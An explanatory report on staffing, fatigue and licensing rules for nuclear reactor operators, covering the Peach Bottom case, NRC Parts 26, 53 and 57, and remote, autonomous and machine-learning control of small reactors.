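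The guards in the videos were waiting in a room in case of an attack. They had no automated reactor to monitor, so long hours of waiting can put people to sleep even without automation.

Control-room staff at other plants have also been inattentive. A supervisor at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts dozed off for several minutes in 2004. In 2010, operators at River Bend in Louisiana browsed the internet while responsible for the controls, which was harder to notice than sleeping. The NRC later proposed a $140,000 fine.

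### Rules on conduct and fatigue

Peach Bottom's crews already had rules for control room conduct before the shutdown. In 1981 the NRC had told plants to ban games, horseplay, radios, television and unrelated reading from control rooms, and to keep operators alert and watching their instruments. It repeated the advice in 1985 and sent the list out again after the shutdown. In January 1989 it adopted a policy statement on how it expected people to behave while operating a plant.

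That June the NRC issued its first fitness-for-duty rule, Part 26, which took effect in January 1990. It required plants to test workers at random for drugs and alcohol and to train supervisors to notice when someone seemed unfit to work. The agency had been developing these measures before the Peach Bottom case. They were not mainly meant to address fatigue, and a sleepy operator could pass the drug and alcohol tests.

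The NRC added detailed fatigue rules to Part 26 on 31 March 2008, 21 years after the shutdown order. The rules limit working hours and generally require ten hours off between shifts. Employers must assess anyone who reports being, or appears to be, too tired to work safely, and must train staff to recognize fatigue. These rules deal with the cause more directly, but they rely on people to admit that they are tired and to report their colleagues, which Peach Bottom's crews did not do.

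### Presence and attention

The plant's computer recorded each time the drowsy inspector and his partner entered or left the control room. Investigators could tell from this log that both men were out of the room for 27 minutes in the middle of the night, but not whether the inspector had been awake while he was there.

The staffing rules in Section 50.54 require a licensed operator to be present at the controls, and an inspector can check this against a roster or a door log. The NRC also expects the operator to pay attention, but it can seldom prove inattention without a witness.

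A sleeping operator still has some value, since alarms would probably wake him. The protection system would scram the reactor without him, and safety analyses commonly assume that nobody acts for the first ten minutes. But people can think slowly for up to half an hour after waking from deep sleep, and a sleeping operator would miss a gradual fault that the automatic controls were masking.

A second operator helps only if the two don't sleep at the same time. If each dozes independently for a tenth of an eight-hour shift, both will be asleep for 1% of it, or about five minutes. If both make a habit of sleeping in the quiet hours before dawn, they could be asleep together for as long as 48 minutes. A shared habit can disable a whole crew, much as a shared software error can disable all four channels of a protection system.

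During shutdown, German plants used a regular signal to check that operators were responding, and many trains stop if the driver doesn't press a button at intervals. But a driver can learn to press the button almost automatically while half asleep. Giving operators real work at night is probably more effective, and would also help them keep the skills that automation may erode.

Planned naps are another option. In a NASA study published in 1994, airline pilots on long flights who took turns resting in their seats for 40 minutes were more alert afterwards than pilots who had no rest period. Under Part 26, a plant can exclude a break from an operator's working hours if the break gives a real opportunity to nap, but another licensed operator has to be at the controls in the meantime.

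## Whether a reactor that needs no operator action needs an operator

Some small reactors are meant to cool themselves after a shutdown without pumps, electricity or people. If their designers' analysis is right, a crew that fell asleep, as the crews at Peach Bottom did, would not endanger the public. Developers therefore argue that a crew sized for a large plant adds cost without adding safety. The NRC has accepted much of this argument. In 2021 it approved a crew of three for a control room with up to twelve reactors, and since April 2026 its rules have let some plants examine their own operators. But those rules require a licensed person to monitor every reactor that has fuel in it.

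### Reactors that cool themselves

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, has tested this argument with the NRC most thoroughly. Its reactors sit in a pool of water below ground, each inside its own steel containment vessel. Water circulates through the core because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, so there are no coolant pumps to fail. If the plant loses all power, the control rods drop and valves move to positions that let the reactor's heat pass into the pool. A month after shutdown, by the company's figures, a reactor that was producing 160 megawatts of heat gives off about 0.4 megawatts, which air can carry away even if the pool has boiled dry.

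NuScale's safety analysis does not count on any operator action in the accidents that the plant must be able to withstand.

Two other designs have passed tests on real reactors. In April 1986, engineers at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, switched off its main coolant pumps at full power after disabling the automatic scram. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons leaked out, and the chain reaction died down without damaging the fuel. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut the power to each of the two gas-cooled reactors at Shidaowan and let them cool with no emergency cooling system running.

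If nobody has to act to keep the public safe, the usual four licensed people per shift are hard to justify. They would add about $92 per megawatt-hour at a 5-megawatt microreactor. The owner would still need people to test equipment and notice when a valve is wearing out, but unlicensed workers already do much of that at large plants.

### Twelve reactors in one control room

NuScale's first design had up to twelve 50-megawatt reactors. The older staffing rules would have required twelve operators at the controls, plus supervisors. NuScale asked to run the whole plant with six licensed people.

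NuScale analysed the tasks its operators would have to do and built a simulator of the twelve-reactor control room. Crews then worked through scenarios with faults in several reactors at once, to test whether they could finish the important tasks in time without being overloaded. The NRC accepted a crew of six when it reviewed the design. NuScale later tested crews of three, and in 2021 the NRC's staff approved that number too, with no shift technical advisor. Cutting three posts reduces the licensed staff by about 16 people and saves about $2.8 million a year, or 55 cents per megawatt-hour with all twelve reactors running.

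The NRC's staff reasoned that a NuScale crew would have few important tasks in an accident and plenty of time to do them. In its replies to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that the NuScale decision was a precedent for operating without a shift technical advisor.

The simulator tests were limited because nobody had built a NuScale plant, so the simulator could only behave as the designers expected the real one to. A crew of three also has little reserve if one member falls ill or an earthquake disrupts all twelve reactors at once. NuScale would expect the reactors to shut down and cool themselves while the crew watched, which is reasonable if the passive systems work as designed.

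A reactor that needs no operator action for days after an accident may still be vulnerable to a well-meant mistake during recovery. In 2020 the ACRS, the NRC's panel of outside experts, raised this concern about NuScale's design. In some accidents, water in the reactor boils, and the steam condenses and flows back. Most of the boron stays behind, so the returning water contains little of it and can collect outside the core. If operators later add water to bring the plant back to normal, they could push this water into the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design to mix the water better, but the committee was still concerned about the recovery.

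### The five tests in Part 53

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026. It divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" relies on its operators to limit the effects of an accident, and a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not. To count as self-reliant, a plant must pass five tests, according to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

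1. It meets the safety limits, including the limits on radiation doses to the public, without counting on human action.
2. Its risk assessment reaches the same result for the wider range of events that the designers have to analyse.
3. The designers have not assigned a person any function that safety depends on.
4. No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure requires someone to operate them by hand.
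5. The plant's layers of protection do not depend on any important human action.

The fourth test covers harmful operator actions as well as failures to act. Three Mile Island would have failed it because an operator there could turn down the emergency pumps by mistake.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, suggested that 72 hours without human action should be enough. The NRC rejected a fixed time limit as arbitrary. It requires a plant to reach an end state defined in its safety analysis, however long that takes. A reactor whose cooling tank lasts five days without refilling would pass a 72-hour test but would probably fail the NRC's, unless it no longer needed the tank by then.

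Another commenter asked the NRC to list digital software among the features that could satisfy the fourth test. The NRC refused this too, because it wanted highly robust protection against human error. But elsewhere in the same document, it says applicants may use automation to meet the tests. Developers who rely on software may not know how much of it the NRC will accept until the agency reviews their design.

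### A licence with no name on it

Self-reliant plants use generally licensed reactor operators. According to eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the rule itself licenses anyone whose job may involve moving the plant's controls and who keeps to the conditions. Operators don't apply for a licence, and the NRC doesn't send them one.

The general licence exists because of the Atomic Energy Act. One commenter suggested that the NRC accept operators certified by the plant's owner. The NRC replied that the Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, so owners can't set up their own systems. A general licence meets this requirement with much less work than licensing each operator individually.

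The NRC's May 2026 proposal for microreactors, known as Part 57, would go a little further:

| | Existing plants | Part 53, general licence | Part 57 proposal, general licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the operator | NRC gives the operating test and approves the written one | Owner, under a programme the NRC has approved | Owner, under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Training programme | NRC can approve it | NRC must approve it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
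| Medical examination | Every two years | None required | None required |
| Renewal | Every six years | None | None |
| How the NRC knows who the operators are | It licenses each one | Annual list from the owner | Annual list from the owner |

The NRC can still suspend an operator's general licence, for much the same reasons as it can revoke an individual one.

The Nuclear Energy Institute doubted that a general licence would save enough paperwork to be worthwhile. The NRC estimated the saving at about $2 million per plant, roughly the annual cost of two operator posts.

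A change in crew size could save much more. A plant that depends on its operators has to support its proposed crew with human-factors analysis of what people must do and whether they can do it reliably. A self-reliant plant does not have to justify its crew size in the same way. It needs enough operators to monitor its fueled reactors continually and to ensure that somebody is always responsible for the plant, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*.

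A reactor that needs no operator action would still have at least one person on duty at all hours. At a lone 5-megawatt microreactor, this would add about $22 per megawatt-hour, a high cost for an operator who is unnecessary according to the safety analysis. Owners could reduce this cost by having one person watch several reactors.

Operators at self-reliant plants must also be able to call on someone with a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that good training was a better foundation than a degree, but the NRC kept the requirement. It cited a 1989 policy statement that some situations fall outside any procedure or training, and that people with a scientific education are better prepared to work out the causes of a novel event.

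### The microreactor proposal

Part 57 would cover microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC wants to license these quickly and in large numbers and says its existing staffing rules would be inappropriate for most of them.

Part 57 would divide plants into two classes, using a single limit on radiation dose. If operators have to act to keep an accident within the limit, the plant is "operator-dependent", and the NRC would license each operator individually. These operators would need a medical examination, and the owner could give them the NRC-approved licensing tests. If no operator action is necessary, the plant is "operator-independent" and could use general licences. Its operators would not have to take the separate annual operating test and two-yearly written examination that existing plants require. They could also train on a partial simulator or on the reactor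 itself.

As the NRC describes it, this test is looser than the five in Part 53 because it depends only on whether operators have to act. Other parts of the proposal cover mistakes that could cause an accident. For example, a control location would need a state-of-the-art human-factors design if a credible error there could push doses over the limit. But a plant could apparently be "operator-independent" even if its operators could do serious harm, which is odd given that operators' mistakes worsened the accident at Three Mile Island.

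In the proposal, the NRC also warns that people who work in a small, isolated group may be reluctant to challenge unsafe practices and may easily predict a "random" drug test. It suggests having someone outside the group watch by video, and would require some sites to pool their workers with those of other companies for random testing. Crews at Peach Bottom, a much larger plant, hid their sleeping for months even though three NRC inspectors were based there. At a remote microreactor with one or two people on shift, a bad habit could last much longer. The NRC would answer that it matters much less there because the operators have no safety function.

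Executive Order 14300 required a final rule by 23 November 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. The agency does not appear to have finalized Part 57 by early December.

### Why the shutdown button stays

Both sets of rules require that operators who officially have no safety role be able to shut down the reactor at once. In an emergency, the rules also let these operators approve a departure from the plant's licence to protect the public.

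The NRC doesn't expect operators at an operator-independent plant to influence safety much, but it explains the emergency authority on the grounds that it can't predict every situation a plant might face. An analysis that finds no need for operators can cover only the events that somebody foresaw, which was also the original argument for keeping operators.

The NRC requires a shutdown button for a similar reason, and the button costs little. The 2024 draft of Part 53 required it only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other plants might also work away from the reactor and have no way to stop it immediately. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes of plant.

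Michael Keller of the reactor developer Hybrid Power Technologies wanted one manager on every shift to have authority over everything at the plant, much as Rickover wanted one identifiable person to be responsible. The NRC called Keller's proposal "overly restrictive".

These powers are useful only if the operator understands the plant. Someone who has watched a microreactor for three years without touching the controls may have little idea when to depart from its licence. The general licence relaxes the outside checks on that person's knowledge, so the NRC relies on the owner's training to prepare them for events it considers unpredictable.

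### Designs with little history

Critics mainly object that the NRC classifies a plant based on analysis, before anyone has run it. None of the five tests in Part 53 depends on how long a similar reactor has operated.

Romney Duffey, a nuclear safety researcher, asked how anyone could judge whether a plant had enough back-up systems when risk assessments have limits and their lists of accidents are incomplete. The NRC replied that it would have to decide for each application, because designs differ so much. This did not answer his question about accidents the assessments leave out.

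At Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, water leaked repeatedly from the bearings of the machines that circulated the helium coolant. In June 1984 the reactor scrammed, but six of its 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop, and the operators drove them in with motors. The fuel was robust and the reactor was slow to overheat, as the designers had promised, but the leaks kept causing trouble the designers had not planned for.

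The ACRS has urged designers of new reactors to search for possible accidents without starting from a list made for older reactors. This should uncover more possible accidents, although nobody can know how many it misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued since 2021 that many "advanced" designs are not clearly safer than existing plants, and that developers may need to test prototypes before selling commercial reactors.

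New York State opposed the general licence. It wanted these operators to be licensed like other operators and to meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that these operators do hold a licence, and that medical rules exist for people whose sudden illness could affect safety. New York also worried that individual staffing plans would make it harder for states and the public to know what a plant had promised. The NRC said the plans would be public.

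Senators Edward Markey and Bernie Sanders voted against the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to develop a way to license microreactors. Markey objected to a provision that the agency's mission should include not unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. His objection concerned the NRC's priorities rather than operators, but those priorities bear on how hard the agency will question a developer's analysis.

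In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The first plant of a design that needs no operator action should still qualify for a review. Later plants of the same design might not, even if the first has run for only a year or two.

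Developers can reply that their claims rest partly on physics that engineers have tested, as in Idaho and at Shidaowan. A microreactor's accident would also be smaller. A 5-megawatt reactor produces about 1/200 as much heat as a 1,000-megawatt plant, and contains correspondingly less of the short-lived radioactive material that causes much of the danger in the first days after an accident. These are good reasons to accept a smaller crew, but weaker reasons to relax the outside examination of that crew at the first plant of a new design, where surprises are most likely. The NRC could examine operators individually at the first few plants and stop once the design had run for some years without surprises. This would cost about $2 million per plant, which is little compared with the cost of building the reactor.

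### Canada and Britain

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission requires each plant's owner to work out its minimum staff from an analysis of the most demanding events, rather than from a staffing table, and to show in exercises that this number is enough. The method resembles Part 53's, but Canada uses it for large plants too. The commission still certifies control-room operators individually. In April 2025 it allowed Ontario Power Generation to build a small boiling water reactor at Darlington, with passive cooling designed to last about a week without operator action. The company will have to justify its crew when it seeks the separate licence it needs to run the reactor.

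Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does not license individual operators or set how many a plant must have. A site's licence requires the company to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control operations that may affect safety, and inspectors judge whether it has enough competent people. Under the regulator's design principles, a plant should not normally need human action in roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault. A developer could therefore propose a very small crew without asking for an exemption, but it would have to persuade the inspectors that the crew was adequate.

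## Remote and autonomous operation of small reactors

Operators may not need to be near a reactor if they can always stop it. The NRC's Part 57 proposal would let developers put the control room off site or build a reactor that runs without commands from anyone. Very small reactors have run unattended or under radio command, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have controlled a US commercial power reactor from off site. Developers still have to decide what a reactor should do when its communication link fails and how one crew would handle several sites needing it at once.

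### Monitoring, remote operation and autonomy

Suppose a pump starts to overheat at a microreactor that powers a mine, and the operator works in a city 500 miles away. With remote monitoring, she sees the temperature rise and phones someone at the mine. With remote operation, she lowers the reactor's power herself. With autonomous operation, the reactor's control system lowers the power, and she learns of it afterwards.

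Remote monitoring is already routine. Since the early 1990s the NRC has required US plants to send it live readings during an emergency, but its staff can't operate plant equipment through that connection.

Under the NRC's strict proposed definition of autonomous operation, a reactor would have to perform its operating and safety functions without human intervention, external commands or "active control system input", in accidents as well as in normal running. Read literally, this covers only a reactor that stays steady through its own physics, not one run by a computer. Applicants could use a different definition if their safety analysis supported it. Developers usually use the term more loosely, for a reactor in which routine control decisions are automated and don't need a person's approval.

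### Why developers want it

The NRC expects microreactors to be useful in remote communities, on military bases and in disaster relief. Few licensed operators live in such places. The NRC's cost analysis for Part 57 assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each applicant had one reactor with one operator post, each post took 5.3 people to staff, and all the reactors ran at once, they would need about 11,800 operators. That is more than three times the number licensed for US power reactors today.

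Sharing operators among reactors would also save money. One operator post adds about $22 per megawatt-hour at a single 5-megawatt reactor, but about $1.10 if 20 such reactors share it.

Microreactor owners can also better afford a shutdown. At a large plant, staffing one operator post for a year costs as much as losing about 15 hours of output. A 5-megawatt reactor that replaces diesel power at an assumed $300 per megawatt-hour would have to stand idle for about 26 days to lose the same amount.

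### What Part 57 would require

An applicant that wanted remote operation would have to show that its reactor could run safely from off site, and could reach and stay in safe shutdown even in abnormal conditions. For remote monitoring, it would have to keep sensitive data from potential attackers and protect the readings that people need to keep the public safe. For autonomous operation, it would have to describe and assess the features that let the reactor run and stay safe by itself.

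The NRC would mostly judge the details case by case. Each applicant would propose its own number of operators in a staffing plan, which would need NRC approval. An operator's general licence would cover the "facility or facilities" where that person is employed, so one person could operate reactors at several sites.

The NRC is willing to consider remote and autonomous operation because of the conditions a reactor would have to meet to use Part 57. In an accident chosen to cover a broad range of others, the dose to anyone outside the site would have to be no more than 1 rem, roughly what an American gets from natural background radiation in three years. The reactor's power would also have to fall naturally as it heated up, and its decay heat would have to escape without pumps.

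Some provisions matter most for unstaffed sites. If the fresh fuel at such a site averaged between 10% and 20% uranium-235, the owner would have to do a physical inventory at least every six months, instead of every twelve. Existing US plants mostly use fuel below 5%, which would be less useful to a thief. The owner would also have to analyse a sabotage attack, assuming that operators could do nothing to help. If the resulting radiation dose could be too high, the site would need equipment to detect intruders, but police or other armed responders could come from elsewhere to stop them. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the agency's website, targeted inspections would replace full-time resident inspectors.

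The NRC expects remote and autonomous operation to be a "paradigm shift". Although its proposal already allows both, it asked the public whether it should allow them at all at plants where an accident would have low consequences, and what extra requirements or guidance its reviewers would need.

Nobody seems to have raised remote or autonomous operation at the public meeting on 20 May. The NRC's summary, *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), lists about 30 questions and remarks, none of them on either subject. One person asked whether cybersecurity protections would remain. Another asked whether the dose limit applied to each reactor or to several connected reactors together. A third mentioned that the NRC's outside safety advisers had criticized the rule as too broad. The meeting is weak evidence of what people think, because they could send written comments until 15 June.

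### When the link fails

A remote operator can't use the shutdown button that Part 57 would require if the link to the reactor is broken. A satellite connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such connections, if independent, would be down at the same time for about half a minute a year. If 1% of failures affected both, perhaps because they shared a power supply, that would rise to more than five minutes.

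The simplest response to a lost connection is for the reactor to shut down immediately, much as control rods fall when their magnets lose power. But if the reactor heats an Arctic village, shutting it down every time a snowstorm blocks the signal could endanger more people than it protects. If the reactor keeps running, nobody off site can monitor it or shut it down.

A timer would be a reasonable compromise. The control room would send a signal to equipment at the site every few seconds. After a minute without one, the equipment could switch to a second link. After ten minutes it could lower the power, and after an hour it could shut the reactor down unless a qualified person at the site took charge. The right times would depend on the reactor and on how badly people needed its heat. The protection system wouldn't use the link, so it would work throughout.

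### Orders and false orders

A shutdown is nearly always safe for the reactor, so it makes sense to let several people order one, such as the remote operator, an operator at a second control centre, and someone at the site with a switch wired directly to the rods. Restarting needs tighter control, so an owner could require two operators to approve it and a person at the site to check the plant first.

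The equipment also has to verify that a command is genuine. Encryption hides a message from outsiders but doesn't prove who sent it, so the control room can add a digital signature, which it computes with a secret key and the reactor's equipment checks. Each command also needs a serial number, so that the equipment can reject a real order to raise power that an attacker has recorded and sent again. It needs an expiry time as well, in case a broken link delays an order until conditions have changed.

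Signing commands does not protect a reactor if someone steals the key or tricks an operator. The local equipment should therefore refuse any command that would take the reactor outside fixed limits, even if the signature is valid. False shutdown orders are harder to guard against because the equipment is designed to accept shutdown orders easily. An attacker who shut down 20 reactors at once in January could leave 20 communities without heat.

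Remote monitoring avoids most of these problems. A plant can send its readings through a one-way device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back. Remote operation is much riskier because it needs a path for commands into the plant.

### Who fixes things

Remote operators would need a way to get workers to the equipment promptly. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the workers who reopened the jammed valves were already in the building. A technician going to an unstaffed site might need a flight, and bad weather could delay it for days.

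Developers hope that using fewer moving parts will reduce repairs. Some plan to replace a whole reactor instead of refuelling it at the site. But sensors still drift and connections come loose. When two sensors give different readings, a remote operator may have no way to tell which is right, while someone at the site could check a local gauge.

One practical answer is to train a local resident, such as the mechanic who maintains the town's diesel generators. Part 57 would let unlicensed "auxiliary operators" work on equipment other than the reactor's controls. The mechanic could inspect the plant and do simple repairs, and specialists could travel in for other work.

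### Twenty reactors and one operator

Suppose each reactor has one alarm every two days that needs a person's attention, and each alarm takes half an hour to handle. Twenty reactors would then produce ten alarms a day, or five hours of work. One operator would be busy with alarms 21% of the time, so about two of the ten would arrive while she was handling another.

The table uses a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. The costs are for 5-megawatt reactors.

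| Reactors | Operators on duty | Alarm work per day | Chance that a new alarm finds everyone busy | Operator cost per megawatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 5 hours | 21% | $1.10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 hours | 2% | $2.20 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 hours | 36% | $0.44 |
| 100 | 3 | 25 hours | 10% | $0.66 |

On ordinary days, then, a second operator makes a big difference and costs little. But the formula assumes that alarms at different sites are independent. On the worst days they would not be, because a storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update could affect every reactor at once. If twenty reactors each raised an alarm that took half an hour to handle, the last would wait nine and a half hours with one operator and four and a half with two.

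An operator with alarms at 20 reactors could sort them first by looking at each reactor for two minutes, which would take 40 minutes. If only two had a serious problem, she could deal with both in another hour. This works only if two minutes is enough to tell which alarms are serious, and the crew at Three Mile Island, with one reactor, failed to recognize a leak for more than two hours.

The size of a fleet should therefore depend on how long each reactor can stay safe until help arrives. NuScale's simulator tests with twelve reactors are the closest precedent, but those reactors would all be in the same plant as their crew and would not depend on a satellite link.

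### What has actually run this way

Most of the evidence comes from very small reactors or from reactors with operators close by.

| Reactor | Size | What was remote or automatic | Who was nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNAP-10A, a US satellite, 1965 | About 500 watts of electricity | Startup by radio command, then 43 days of operation | Nobody |
| SLOWPOKE-2, Canadian research reactors, from the 1970s | 20 kilowatts of heat | Unattended running overnight, with remote monitoring | Staff on call |
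| MIT research reactor, 1980s | 5 megawatts of heat | Computer control of power in experiments | Licensed operators |
| PULSTAR, North Carolina State University, from about 2010 | 1 megawatt of heat | Live readings for students in other countries | Licensed operators |
| KRUSTY, a NASA and Energy Department test in Nevada, 2018 | A few kilowatts of heat | Power that adjusted itself to changes in cooling | Operators in a control room |

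SNAP-10A is the clearest case of remote operation. The drawback was that nobody could go up to repair the reactor after an electrical fault elsewhere on the satellite apparently caused it to shut down. KRUSTY is the best example of autonomy in the NRC's strict sense. When engineers reduced the cooling to imitate faults during a 28-hour run, the core warmed slightly and its power fell without anyone moving a control.

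Operators in North Carolina move the controls during PULSTAR's classes. The classes could easily be mistaken for remote operation because students abroad watch the instruments on a screen, talk to the operators and see the power change.

Vendors and laboratories have done much of their testing without nuclear fuel. In 2022 Idaho National Laboratory connected a computer model to an electrically heated device that imitated part of a microreactor, and let the model adjust the heat. Westinghouse has also built an electrically heated version of its eVinci microreactor, which the company wants to run with very little help from operators. In 2024 the NRC approved control equipment that Westinghouse intends to use for eVinci. Electrically heated tests can show that software and heat removal work together, but the heaters don't reproduce a chain reaction.

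Federal pilot reactors could provide better evidence about remote and autonomous operation. In 2025 the Department of Energy began a programme that aimed to have at least three new reactors critical by 4 July 2026. That goal did not require remote control, since a reactor can go critical with its operators on site. The military's Project Pele, a transportable reactor of 1 to 5 megawatts, was not expected to run in Idaho until about 2028.

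In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use data from federal demonstration reactors in their applications for commercial reactors, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions. If operators ran a federal reactor from a distant control room, the results could help a later applicant, who would still have to show that its own communication links and staff were adequate.

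### Artificial intelligence as a controller

A microreactor can run automatically without machine learning, as CANDU plants have used ordinary control programs since the 1970s. Researchers hope learned models will notice faults earlier or adapt to a new reactor with less engineering work. They disagree less than one might expect about how much authority to give these models.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, MSBAI, built for several kinds of engineering work. A learned model proposes an action, a separate set of rules checks it against hard limits, and an established physics calculation serves as the final check. A person can override the system. In a reactor, for example, the model might suggest withdrawing a rod. The rules would reject the move if it was too fast, and the physics calculation would reject it if the fuel would get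 too hot.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's confidence in its own answer can't replace an independent check, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers about conditions absent from its training data. Such checks predate modern machine learning. In experiments at MIT in the 1980s, a separate program allowed reactor power to rise only while the control rod could still level it off in time.

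The system's strongest results come from outside the nuclear field. In 100 attempts to simulate airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, it raised the share of usable simulations from under 1% to 74%. It was also tested on tracking objects in space. For reactors, the only reported result is that the method could detect abnormal behaviour, and a microreactor model good enough for control is still only planned.

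The division of authority makes sense, but the rules and the physics calculation depend on accurate readings. At Three Mile Island, a calculation that relied on the indicator lamp would have treated the stuck-open relief valve as shut. A checker can also block a bad action without finding a good one, so the reactor needs a safe state to fall back on when the checker rejects every proposal.

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose the control actions itself. The model has 360 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. It first learned what valid control rod commands look like, and then which commands produce a requested change in power. A reactor simulator carried out each command and measured the result.

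With 1,000 training examples, the model brought the power to within 1% of the target in 6% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92% of runs and no longer missed by more than 10%. After some adaptation, it also had a success rate above 94% on a second, simpler simulator.

The training examples included four patterns of rod movement, but the model moved a single group of rods about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned which method was most reliable. It is unclear how well the model would perform if that group got stuck.

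The test at each training size consisted of 2,000 simulations. Even if none of them missed by more than 10%, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a reactor that changed power once a day would have such a miss about every two years. The 92% is not directly comparable with the performance of existing equipment, because an ordinary controller keeps measuring and correcting the power, while this model had to get each change right with a single command.

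Lee and colleagues describe the model as one possible component of a system with separate checks and monitoring, which is close to the arrangement in *GURU*. They don't propose letting it run a reactor alone. They tested it in simulations of normal conditions, without broken sensors or other faults. A distant operator of an unstaffed site would most need help during such faults.
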